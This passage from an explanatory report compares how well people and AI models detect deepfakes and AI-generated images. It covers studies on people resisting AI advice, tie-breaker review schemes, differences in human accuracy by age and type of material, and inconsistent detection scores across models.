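Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found similar stubbornness in more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including one on deepfakes. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong.

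These results don't necessarily contradict those on automation bias. People may defend an opinion they formed before seeing the AI's answer, but those who see the answer first may not have one to defend.

Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, and that a second person break any tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. Tie-breakers agreed with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong.

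Based on these averages, people who saw the AI's advice settled an estimated 52% of disagreements correctly, and tie-breakers an estimated 62%. But following the AI every time would also have been right about 62% of the time. On average, the main contribution of tie-breakers was therefore that a person had approved the decision, though results varied between datasets. Using tie-breakers also did worse than giving people AI advice with explanations in three comparisons on deceptive hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time.

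The method takes a lot of work, because a person has to judge every case and a second person was needed in 22% to 49% of them. A social network could reduce the work by using the method only on flagged posts, but reviewers would then know that the detector had flagged every post they saw. To keep their judgement independent, the company would have to mix in posts that the detector had not flagged. This would add work but also uncover some of the detector's misses.

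### How well people detect fakes without AI

Supporters sometimes reply that people are no better than the detectors they would replace. Human accuracy depends heavily on the material and on who is judging. In the portrait study, people were right 85% of the time, but accuracy fell from about 88% for those in their twenties to about 66% for those in their sixties. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people judged deliberately difficult pictures and averaged 54%, barely better than guessing.

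*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) found that people were 69% accurate on images of everyday life and 60% accurate on more unusual scenes. Like many chatbots, they tended to call images real, recognising about 80% of the real images in both groups but only 58% of the everyday fakes and 40% of the unusual ones.

Kim and colleagues make the fairest comparison, because people and models judged the same portraits. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 92.8%. Judging from the figures, it recognised about 87% of the AI images and mistook about 1.5% of the real photographs for AI images, so it made both kinds of error less often than the average adult. Claude Fable 5 recognised all 132 AI images but mistook 22.7% of the real photographs for AI images.

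The models were also less consistent than one would expect from their scores. Each judged the portraits after seeing four labelled examples. Over six runs, five of them with different examples, the average model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the pictures. Claude Opus 4.8 misclassified 68% of the real portraits as AI-generated, although it had flagged none of the 21 genuine photographs in *VendorBench-100*. A company can't assume that a model that rarely flags genuine pictures in one test will do the same with other pictures and instructions.

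People can get better at spotting AI-generated media with practice. A 30-minute training session in 2024 helped US government analysts tell real images from AI-generated ones, according to *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026). Feedback is less dependable with deepfakes that combine video and sound. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people did better when they judged the same clips again after feedback on each one, but they still made many mistakes and changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

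Professional fact-checkers often disagree about whether a claim is true. Gavi describes a preliminary study in which an early 2025 version of Grok agreed with human fact-checkers about 55% of the time, while fact-checkers agreed with each other 64% of the time. Some of Grok's apparent errors were therefore probably on claims that fact-checkers would also disagree about.
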